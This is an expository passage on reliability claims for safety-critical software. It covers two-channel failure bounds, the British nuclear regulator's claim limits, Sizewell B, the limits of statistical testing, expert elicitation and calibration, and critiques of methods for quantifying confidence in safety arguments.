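Multiplying the two averages gives about 1.2 in 100,000, which is roughly eight times too low.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such dependence is concern about faults that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. They assign this possibility a probability $C$, the common-cause term, and assume that both channels then fail on every demand. They treat the assessor's remaining beliefs about the two channels as independent, which gives

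$$P(\text{both fail}) \leq C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average values for the two parameters when there is no such shared fault. With $C$ at 1 in 100,000, $P_A$ at 1 in 1,000 and $P_B$ at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with $P_B$ at 1 in 1,000 and gets 1.1 in 100,000. Making the backup ten times less likely to be imperfect therefore cuts the total by slightly less than half. No further improvement in either channel can bring the total below 1 in 100,000.

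An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows the kind of fault that $C$ represents. The tanks feeding two of the engines ran empty while others still held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving fuel between tanks had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, but the system had rated it healthier than its partner. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the designers had set the aircraft's warning computer to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common-cause failure, which arose from a mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health.

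They think assessors could plausibly put the probability of a genuine shared fault as low as 1 in 10 million. They set $C$ higher, at 1 in 100,000, a figure borrowed from British claim limits, so that it can also cover any other dependence in the assessor's beliefs. This value is too small in the example of the doubtful organisation, where $C$ would have to be about 9 in 100,000. Doubt about an organisation's competence can make both channels look worse even if they have no fault in common, so an assessor with such a doubt needs to allow for it explicitly.

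Another approach avoids $C$ and asks the assessor only for separate beliefs about each channel. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) applies the sum-of-doubts rule to channels, a result that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

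The remaining 15% is a problem for anyone who needs a single failure probability. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that $p_B$ is below 1 in 100. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong and the system always fails, so the bound on the system's failure probability is about 5 in 100.

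As with the fall-back claims for a single system, a weak claim that the assessor is sure of helps enormously. If the assessor is also certain that $p_A$ is below 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ below 1 in 10, the formula gives about 5 in a million. (The paper prints 10 in a million, because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

Engineers sometimes multiply deliberately pessimistic estimates, hoping that the pessimism will make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show how much pessimism is enough. It is sufficient to add one standard deviation (SD) to each average:

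$$E[p_A\,p_B] \leq \big(E[p_A] + \text{SD}(p_A)\big)\big(E[p_B] + \text{SD}(p_B)\big).$$

This gives 1.6 in 10,000 for the doubtful organisation, safely above the correct figure of 1 in 10,000. Each estimate has to be almost four times its average, which is more pessimism than an engineer might expect to need.

### "Not worse than independence"

Many systems have two complex channels, neither of which could plausibly be perfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo discussed one such system with engineers who were trying to license it. The target was a pfd of 1 in a million, and the engineers claimed 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other. The engineers thought both figures were so cautious that multiplying them would not understate the system's pfd, even if the channels' failures were somewhat dependent.

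Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, object that this relies on pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about how the two fail together, without measuring either. They start instead from a belief that an assessor might be able to state, such as being 90% sure that the channels are no worse than independent, meaning that the probability that both fail together is no greater than the product of their pfds. Being 90% sure that the channels are exactly independent makes little sense, because independence is a single point on a range from never failing together to always failing together.

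Let $d$ be the doubt about this, and let $p_A$ now be the pfd of the better channel and $p_B$ that of the other. If the channels are worse than independent, they still can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. The chance that both fail is therefore at most

$$(1-d)\,p_A\,p_B + d\,p_A.$$

This has the same form as the fall-back calculation for testing and static analysis. With doubts of 5% and 10% for the two legs and $d$ at 10%, it gives the same 0.95%.

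For two channels with pfds of 1 in 1,000 and a 10% doubt about their independence, the bound on the probability of joint failure is about 1 in 10,000. This is ten times better than one channel, whereas independence would make it a thousand times better. Testing the complete system helps because it would probably reveal channels that often fail together. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000 and the doubt to under 4%.

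The method can also run backwards, from the target to the largest doubt that an assessor can afford. For the engineers' system, the product of the two claimed pfds is already 1 in a million. Taken at face value, those figures leave no room for doubt at all. The engineers would have to say how much better than claimed they really believe the channels to be. The table shows the largest doubt that still supports a target of 1 in a million, using Littlewood and Povyakalo's figures for systems that have passed tests and their formula for those with no tests:

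| Channel pfds | No tests | 10,000 clean tests | 50,000 clean tests | 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 22.9% |

With few tests, it helps if one channel nearly meets the target alone, but this defeats the purpose of building a reliable system from two modest channels. With 100,000 tests, the split between the channels hardly matters. This is far fewer than the 4.6 million tests needed to show the same pfd by testing alone. Assessors expected about 50,000 test cases for the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor.

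The calculation assumes the channels' pfds are known. In practice an assessor would have to use cautious estimates, which need their own evidence. As with the bound for a single system, the result is conservative only for the chance of failure on the next demand.

The only data Littlewood and Povyakalo offer on whether a doubt of 10% or 20% is reasonable come from Knight and Leveson's experiment. For 139 of 162 pairs of programs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the pair was no worse than independent, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. This is weak support, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, particularly for programs that rarely fail. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so any pair including one of them would pass the test automatically. Littlewood and Povyakalo add that neither the problem nor the way the students worked was comparable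 to a real safety-critical project.

Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method may be most useful to regulators who want to challenge a claim. A regulator can take the operator's own figures for the channels and the tests, calculate the largest doubt that would still support the claim, and ask why the operator's doubt is smaller than that. Records of real systems would help to answer this if operators logged each time one channel failed and the other worked. In 2013, Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no system whose operators did so routinely.

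## How strong a claim may a single leg carry?

Britain's nuclear regulator sets claim limits for computer-based systems, so operators must sometimes claim less than their evidence seems to prove. These limits apply to channels. A leg of an argument has a separate but closely related limit, which comes from the doubt in its assumptions.

### The British limits

Issue 7 of ONR's guide on computer-based systems, published in December 2023, gives 1 in 10,000 as the lowest pfd that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. ONR would consider a case for a lower figure if software engineering improved. It has scheduled the guide for review in December 2026.

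Less important systems have weaker limits. ONR puts each system into one of three classes, according to how much safety depends on it, and links the classes to the international standard IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level calls for more demanding development techniques than the one below.

| Class | Range of pfds | Techniques ONR expects | Starting claim | Claim limit |
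|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

An operator with an unusually strong case for a class 2 or class 3 system can move from the starting claim to the limit, which is ten times better, but this is not possible for a class 1 system. In IEC 61508, SIL 3 covers pfds from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, and SIL 4 covers the next band, down to 1 in 100,000. ONR expects SIL 4 techniques across both bands but accepts a claim of only 1 in 10,000, the weakest pfd in the SIL 4 band.

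At the other end of the scale, an operator may claim a pfd of about 3 in 10 for a computer-based system without special justification. ONR chose this unusual figure to make it clear that claims of around 1 in 10 do need special justification.

Under a separate rule, ONR allows a pfd of about 1 in 10 for several weak computer systems taken together, because their software might all fail together and it is hard to tell how likely that is. Suppose a plant has three of these systems, such as controls and alarms, each able to stop a fault from developing and each with a pfd of 1 in 10. If a fault arises once a year, the main protection system has to be good enough for a fault that reaches it once in ten years. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of multiplying the three pfds, which would give once in 1,000 years and let the operator argue that the protection system hardly matters and belongs in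 a lower class.

Other countries' regulators have settled on the same figure for a single system. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, including the UK, Canada, China, Germany and South Korea. They agree to treat any claim of a pfd below 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system "with extreme caution", which is a little softer than a limit. They are blunter than ONR about combining weak systems, and don't allow an operator to use four systems with pfds of 1 in 10 in place of one system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000.

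The figure comes from an older rule about redundant equipment. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the final report of a study group that advised the UK's nuclear safety committee, gives the history. British practice was to claim no better than 1 in 100,000 for a system with several identical channels, because a shared cause could disable them all. The rule applies especially to identical copies of a program. In 1991 the regulator's inspectors judged that a demanding enough procedure could support a claim of about 1 in 10,000 for software, but that nobody could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000 with the techniques of the time. ONR still cites its principle on common-cause failure, EDR.3, and paragraph 185 of its Safety Assessment Principles among the grounds for the limit.

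### The two legs behind each claim

To claim anything better than 3 in 10, an operator has to build a case with two legs.

In the first leg, which ONR calls "production excellence", the operator shows that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. The evidence includes their use of recognised standards, their quality management and a test programme that covers every function of the system. People who took no part in the specification or design must check the system against its specification.

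In the second leg, independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. It analyses the code without running it, checks how the developers worked and assesses whether their tests were good enough. The team normally starts only after the supplier has finished its checks and corrections, so that it examines the software that will run in the plant.

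ONR tries to keep the evidence for the two legs apart. If the first leg has a weakness, the operator must compensate with extra work aimed at it, and can't also count that work towards the second leg. Using static analysis in both legs is acceptable if, for example, the second team uses a different tool.

The legs still depend on each other. When the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. British procedure therefore already incorporates Bloomfield and Littlewood's expectation that a failure in one leg should lower trust in the other.

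Both of these legs have to be sound, although a strong one can reduce what ONR asks of the other. A cautious assessor would therefore add the doubts about the two legs rather than multiply them.

An independent assessment doesn't usually add a leg to a safety case. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, independent assessors normally examine the legs rather than produce them. At Sizewell B, however, the buyer's independent assessors put in about as much effort as the developer, used different techniques and generated new evidence, so part of their work became a leg.

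### Where testing runs out

Statistical testing is the only part of either leg that produces a pfd directly. Solving the earlier formula for the number of failure-free tests needed to show a pfd below $p$ with confidence $c$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}.$$

For 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, this is ONR's figure of about 46,000, which the international task force rounds to 50,000. Each tenfold improvement in the claim takes ten times as many tests. Littlewood and colleagues report that each test of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes, which gives a sense of the cost:

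| Claim: the pfd is below | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Running time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 46 million | 440 years |

As the claim gets stronger, the tests have to match the plant's real demands more and more closely. This does more than running time to set the limit at 1 in 10,000, since ten test rigs side by side could get through 460,000 tests in five months.

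Suppose the engineers have overlooked one kind of demand, and the software fails on all demands of that kind. If they make up 1 in 5,000 of the real demands, the true pfd is at least 1 in 5,000, but the engineers could run 46,000 tests without a failure because the tests omit them. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the engineers must be confident that they have missed no such kind of demand more common than 1 in 10,000, and a claim of 1 in 10 million requires the same confidence down to 1 in 10 million. If the tests come from simulations of plant faults, the simulation software needs validation too, as the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software notes. The test oracle has to meet a similar standard.

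Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far beyond anything that testing can show. For a system with a constant failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour,

$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Even a billion hours of operation without failure, or about 115,000 years, would give only 63% confidence that the system meets the target, because a system that exactly met it would have a 37% chance of running that long without failing. Reaching 99% confidence would take more than 500,000 years of operation. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need over 500 years to accumulate that much, with no change to the software during that time.

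Software may still be that reliable. Littlewood and colleagues mention aircraft software that has run for years on hundreds of aircraft without failing. But that evidence comes long after the regulator has had to decide whether to let the aircraft fly. It is also weak evidence about the next system, which will have new features and often a different development process.

### Sizewell B

When a plant needs more reliability than one system may claim, the designer can add a second system, as at Sizewell B. The reactor's protection had to have a pfd of 1 in 10 million, a thousand times lower than the limit for a single computer-based system. According to ONR, the claim was typically 1 in 1,000 for the computer-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system, which multiply to 1 in 10 million.

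The primary system had four redundant channels, but they ran identical copies of the software, so for software failures they counted as one.

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000 is correct only if the two systems fail independently. The case for independence was that the secondary system was simple hardware, whose failures ONR considers mostly random because they happen when a component breaks. A relay is no more likely to stick when the plant presents a demand that the software can't handle. A second program might well have failed on the same demand as the first. The designers could still have made a mistake in the hardware, but it was simple enough for Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a possibly perfect channel to apply.

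Littlewood and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb, based partly on Knight and Leveson's experiment, that diverse software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. If Sizewell B had used a second computer system, and the better of the two had a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, the pair would have reached about 1 in 100,000, which is still a hundred times higher than the plant needed.

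The claim for the primary system was modest, but people disagreed about whether the evidence was enough. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the quality of the development, the analysis of the code and the tests already done supported a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Others wanted tests statistically representative of real demands. By the figures above, these would have taken about 16 days to run, although ONR warns that much of the effort goes into defining the tests and building the equipment.

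The extra tests would have supported the same claim with more confidence. Littlewood and colleagues could find no objective principle for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary. The claim limit didn't settle the question, because it restricts the probability of failure on demand but not how confident anyone must be in that figure. In its current guide, ONR partly addresses this by asking for 95 to 99% confidence.

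### When both systems are computers

More than thirty years after the Sizewell B assessment, ONR still regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their claims. The key research it cites includes Littlewood and Povyakalo's work on channels that are "not worse than independence". When a function needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware.

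An operator who wants to use two computer systems anyway has to make a special case. This requires a full examination of the scientific and technical issues, a review of how regulators have treated similar cases and, if the system is complex enough, an assessment by an independent third party. The operator has to revisit the case as knowledge improves. Each system must have its own two-leg case, and an independent assessment must look for anything that could make both fail.

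In the 1990s the regulator used a special-case procedure for every software-based safety system, on the grounds that the usual methods of calculating reliability didn't work for them. A single computer system now has a standard route to approval, but pairs of computer systems still go through the special-case procedure, which has no formula for the chance that both fail.

International practice is similar. The members of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software consider complete independence extremely hard, and usually impossible, to demonstrate. They put the true pfd of a pair of systems somewhere between zero and the pfd of the better system. They require designers to use functional diversity wherever possible, such as having one system respond to temperature and the other to pressure, but they don't accept diversity as a substitute for evidence that each system is good enough.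 They also recommend considering a simple backup with no computer in it, though not every member follows this recommendation.

### From channels to legs

These limits all apply to the failure probability of equipment. The equivalent for a leg would be a limit on confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound, set by the doubt about the leg's assumptions, already provides one without a regulator's rule.

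The two kinds of limit meet in the chance that the system fails on the next demand. As in the earlier calculation with fall-back claims, doubt about a leg can add as much as that doubt multiplied by the highest pfd the channel could have if the leg is wrong. For this to be no more than 1 in 10,000, the assessor has to believe one of the following, or something in between:

| Doubt about the leg | Highest pfd if the leg is wrong |
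|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 (the system always fails) |

An operator may have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and use 1 in 10,000 as the chance of failure on the next demand. This assumes that the pfd is still around 1 in 100 or better if the case is wrong. (Even at 1 in 100, the total chance of failure would be about 2 in 10,000.) The assumption is plausible for a system that careful developers built and independent experts examined, but the operator ought to state and defend it.

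Suppose someone claims a pfd of 1 in 10 million for one computer system, also with 99% confidence. The 1% doubt would add no more than 1 in 10 million only if the system's pfd were no worse than 1 in 100,000 even if the case for it were wrong. ONR does not let anyone claim a pfd as low as 1 in 100,000 for a computer system, however good the case is.

On this reading, a claim limit for a channel is a rough allowance for doubt about the leg that supports it. This explains why further tests don't change the limit, since they leave doubt about the assumptions unchanged.

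Some of the regulators' practice therefore applies quite well to legs. An assessor could decide in advance that no testing leg will count for more than, say, 99% confidence unless the operator has evidence about the assumptions. The nuclear rules don't supply this limit. For a test programme, ONR's range of 95 to 99% refers to statistical confidence, which is calculated on the assumption that the tests were representative.

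The rule against combining weak systems applies almost unchanged to the legs of a safety case. ONR gives all the weak systems together about as much credit as one, and the Fréchet bound gives the same result for legs whose dependence is unknown.

However, different kinds of leg need different caps, because a wrong specification usually weakens a proof leg's claim more than unrepresentative tests weaken a testing leg's.

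A limit on a leg is also harder to overcome than a limit on a channel. The designers of Sizewell B got past the limit on one channel by building another. But if every available leg shares the same doubtful assumption, the operator has to investigate that assumption or make a weaker claim.

### Are the limits arbitrary?

Inspectors chose the round figure of 1 in 10,000 by judgement, and nothing in the mathematics of testing singles it out. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues listed what it would take to go beyond this figure as an open research question, and the figure has not changed since.

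The limit also takes no account of evidence beyond a certain point. An operator with 460,000 clean tests can claim no more than one with 46,000, so the limit gives operators no reason to run the extra tests. People may also come to treat the limit as an entitlement, which Littlewood and colleagues warn against. They say any shortfall in the procedure undermines the claim of 1 in 10,000, and a complex or novel system may deserve a more modest one.

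The ATLAS consortium reviewed 52 documents and held workshops with industry and inspectors in 2022 for an ONR-commissioned study of software in plant-wide risk models. According to the study, most of the numbers in these models are best estimates, so if only the software figures are deliberately pessimistic, software failures can dominate the results and draw attention away from hazards that matter more. The consortium also questions the usual assumption that a software failure disables every identical channel, because in some real cases only one failed.

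ONR accepts that operators may sometimes use a best estimate below 1 in 10,000 in a plant-wide risk model. "Best estimate" normally means 50% confidence. After 46,000 tests without a failure, the figure is 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence but about 1.5 in 100,000 at 50% confidence. At the second workshop, inspectors who specialise in control systems worried that such estimates could be used to get weaker claims accepted in the rest of the safety case.

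They have a point, because a figure at 50% confidence barely changes when there is a small chance of a serious error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests were unrepresentative and that the pfd is really 1 in 100. The 50% figure stays at about 1.5 in 100,000. But the average pfd, which determines how many accidents to expect, is at least 1 in 10,000, because the 1% chance alone contributes that much. In this example the claim limit is closer to this average than the best estimate is.

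The inspectors also defended using rough numbers. If a system's hardware and software each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, adding them in a risk model gives 2 in 1,000. A control specialist would still call it 1 in 1,000, because nobody knows the software's pfd to within a factor of two. The inspectors are likely to scrutinize any software claim more precise than a power of ten.

Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, avoids the objection that the numbers are arbitrary by setting levels of rigour for development without assigning a failure rate to the resulting software. Aviation specialists told the ATLAS team that since 1992 no certified jet airliner had been lost because its software failed to meet its requirements. However, they said there had been accidents in which the software met requirements that were themselves unsafe, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

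That record supports the critics in one respect. Developers who follow a rigorous process seem able to write software that matches its requirements far more reliably than 1 in 10,000 suggests. But the record also shows why a limit is useful. Tests that take their expected results from the requirements can't reveal that the requirements are wrong, and neither can a proof that the software meets them. More evidence of this kind doesn't reduce the risk from a bad requirement, so it is reasonable to set a limit beyond which it no longer counts, even though choosing 1 in 10,000 over, say, 1 in 30,000 is a convention.

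The limit on a leg's claim should depend on evidence about the unknown causes of failure. The best source of that evidence is operation in the real plant, because it tests the requirements as well as the software. Inspectors at the workshop described accepting claims for equipment after years of service in the plant in question, mostly at older sites.

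## Where do the probabilities come from, and can they be trusted?

The calculations so far rely on figures such as a 1% doubt that the test demands are representative. Operating experience can eventually replace some of these figures, but a new system has no operating record, so someone has to supply them.

Engineers can estimate some probabilities from past records, such as the likelihood of a sensor fault from experience with similar sensors, an example Bloomfield and Rushby give. For most doubts about an argument, no such records exist. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) point out that surveys provide baseline failure rates for components in some industries, but nobody has comparable data on how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. Experts therefore have to supply most of the probabilities.

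### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get estimates from experts when data are scarce. The organisers define each quantity precisely, choose people who know about it, and ask each for a best estimate and their uncertainty about it.

How overconfident experts' estimates are depends partly on how the question is asked. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for the value they thought most likely and for a range they were 80% sure contained the true value. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, and the study chose 80% because ranges at that level typically show less overconfidence. A safety assessor can't easily rely on 80% ranges, because the doubts that matter in a safety case are often 1% or less.

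*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also warns that experts sometimes report how much outcomes vary between patients when asked how unsure they are about the average. An engineer makes the same mistake by giving a pfd when asked how unsure they are about it.

The Delphi method was one of the first formal elicitation methods, according to *We're only in it for the knowledge?*. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds and without knowing who gave which answer. Barrett and colleagues have tried a version that replaces the experts with language models. Critics of Delphi object to its search for consensus and say that ambiguous questions can sway the results. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* attributes many of these problems to improper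 use of the method.

Consensus can also mislead even when used carefully, because panellists who all learned the same false assumption from the same industry will agree on it. Working in a group doesn't necessarily reduce doubt, either. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports this result for experts assessing risks to bays in New Zealand.

### How often are confident experts wrong?

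Experts are well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they hold with 90% confidence turn out to be true. Physicists provide a good test because they publish error bars, which can be checked against later measurements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) made this comparison. If physicists were well calibrated, only 2% of true values would fall outside their 98% ranges. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven other sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

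Henrion and Fischhoff found the same bias in recommended values, which specialists choose after reviewing all the experiments. This suggests that the bias doesn't come only from experimenters deliberately leaving some sources of error out of their error bars.

People in other professions do no better. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, though Friedman thinks the problem can be corrected.

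Nobody knows whether safety assessors are as overconfident as this. In the median set of physical constants, surprises were seven times as common as they should have been. If assessors erred by the same factor, a stated 1% doubt about an assumption would really be 7%. For the testing leg with 4,603 clean tests, the bound on doubt about the claim would rise from 2% to about 8%. The combined doubt of two independent legs would grow by a larger factor, because multiplying their doubts also multiplies the errors. A combined doubt of 1 in 10,000 would become 49 in 10,000.

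Experts can also be too pessimistic. In the experiment with twelve safety experts described earlier, three were far more pessimistic than the rest, so an assessor's figure may depend heavily on which experts they ask.

Stating a probability as a number at least makes it possible to check. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that nobody can know how good judgements are unless confidence is stated explicitly and compared with what later happens. For very confident judgements, though, this comparison takes a long time. An expert whose 99% judgements are wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting a hundred in a row right. Some assumptions in a safety case may never be clearly confirmed or refuted.

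### How much does the evidence add?

A high confidence figure may owe little to the evidence, because the assessor may have been confident already. Confirmation measures separate the two. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several, including one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

$$\text{Good}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence $E$ if the claim $C$ is true, divided by its probability if $C$ is false. A test that good software passes 99% of the time is nearly worthless if bad software passes it 98% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio.

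Another measure, from John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of $P(C \mid E)/P(C)$, which compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before it. The choice of measure can change how strong the evidence appears. If evidence raises an expert's confidence from 50% to 90%, Keynes's measure is 0.26 using base-10 logarithms, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But the highest possible score from 50% is 0.30. On Good's measure, which has no upper limit, the same change scores 0.95, because the odds rise from 1 to 9.

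Confirmation measures also give a reason to look for a different kind of evidence instead of more of the same. For a second piece of evidence,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

A second piece of evidence raises confidence in a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim is also true. After 4,603 tests without a failure, an assessor who started with every probability of failure on demand (pfd) equally likely gives the next hundred tests a 98% chance of all passing. If they do, confidence in any claim can grow by a factor of at most 1.02. A successful proof could be much more surprising, and so could raise confidence more.

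People can misjudge even simple probabilities. In one experiment, subjects read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the interpretation that subjects were judging how strongly the description supported each claim, and conclude that confirmation measures suit human judgement. If they are right, experts who are asked for a probability may also be reporting how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is.

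### Working through the testing network

The network that Bloomfield and Rushby adapted from Littlewood and Wright, with its added check that the specification is clear enough to test against, shows how such judgements combine. Its made-up inputs for the specification, the system and the test oracle are:

| Judgement | If the specification is correct | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system is correct | 99% | 50% |
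| The specification is testable | 95% | 20% |
| The oracle is correct, given a testable specification | 99% | 2% |
| The oracle is correct, given an untestable one | 70% | 1% |

The specification is 99% likely to be correct. A correct system always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with a bad one. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle.

The paper gives a pass rate of 30% for an incorrect system with a bad oracle, but its results follow only if the rate is about 86%, so the calculation below uses 86%.

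Consider only the incorrect systems. About a third of them come from wrong specifications, which nearly always lead to bad oracles, so 35% of incorrect systems face a bad oracle. Their chance of passing is

$$0.35 \times 0.86 + 0.65 \times 0.05 \approx 0.33.$$

Now suppose that engineers start testing only if the specification is testable. This screens out most of the wrong specifications, and the share of incorrect systems with a bad oracle falls to 10%. The chance that an incorrect system passes becomes

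$$0.10 \times 0.86 + 0.90 \times 0.05 \approx 0.13.$$

| | No check on the specification | Testable specifications only |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before testing | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Correct system passes | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Incorrect system passes | 33% | 13% |
| Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Confidence after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |

The assessor was already 98.5% confident that the system was correct before running any tests. A pass triples the odds, which raises that confidence only to 99.49%. Without the check on the specification, a system that fails the tests still has a 59% chance of being correct.

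Bloomfield and Rushby say the relationships in such a model matter more than the values. The misprint, which changes one number, allows a small test of this. With the printed 30%, an incorrect system passes 14% of the time without the specification check and 8% with it, so the advice to check the specification still holds. But a pass without the check now multiplies the odds that the system is correct by 7.2 instead of 3.0, which largely undermines the judgement that testing is weak evidence.

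### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, then at NASA, examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

For each method, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' worked example to check that they understood it. They then altered the example to look for a result that no sensible engineer would accept, keeping the inventors' weights and rules where they could so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They reproduced ten examples and found counterexamples to nine of those methods. The tenth example was unsuitable for this purpose, and the other two methods had no example they could replicate.

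One counterexample has 21 hazards. In the original version of the argument, the evidence about every hazard is reasonably good. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard terrible, reducing its score for sufficiency from 0.8 to 0.05. Finally, they kept that bad evidence but described nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard:

| Argument | Sufficiency for the top claim | Uncertainty |
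|---|---|---|
| Good evidence on every hazard | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| Terrible evidence on one hazard | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| The same, with nineteen hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the argument in the second row because the good evidence about other hazards outweighs the bad evidence about this one. It rejects the argument in the third row, although the system and what the engineers know about it are the same in both rows.

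Another method produced almost the same confidence in a system's safety whether or not the engineers had a trustworthy list of hazards. Confidence in the system's safety was 90.0% with 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, and 86.4% with only 0.1% confidence in the list.

Some failures came from the questions used in a method. One method scores a list of hazards partly by whether information exists on the competence of the people who wrote the list. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. Because that information exists, the answer is yes, and the method can yield very high confidence in their work.

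A fourth method considers the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it can't distinguish a system whose worst failures are very rare from one whose worst failures are common, even when the second carries about a million times the risk.

Graydon and Holloway object that inventors usually supported a method with one example that gave a plausible answer, and one example can't show that a method is trustworthy. They don't claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong.

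### Does it help to check the logic first?

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they combine two jobs, deciding whether an argument is sound and calculating how strong it is. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish the first job before starting the second. Under their procedure, a hazard with terrible evidence would fail the soundness check, so it would not be averaged with the others.

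Suppose assessors accept twenty subclaims, each that engineers have eliminated a different hazard, with 95% confidence in nineteen and 60% in the last. The average is 93%, but the claim that engineers have eliminated every hazard can't be more than 60% probable, because it requires the weakest subclaim to be true. The average would be correct for a different claim, that the system will cope with whichever single hazard arises, if all twenty hazards were equally likely. Checking the argument's logic won't reveal that someone has chosen the wrong rule for combining the probabilities.

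Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers will draw attention to weak subclaims. This works only if someone looks at the figures for individual subclaims as well as the figure for the top-level claim.

In one example, which they dismiss as contrived, dividing a subclaim changes the answer. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst splits the first into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. A simple solution is to weight each part by its share of the risk. If the ten parts together keep the original weight, the result stays at 72.5%, but the assessor then needs a good source for the weights.

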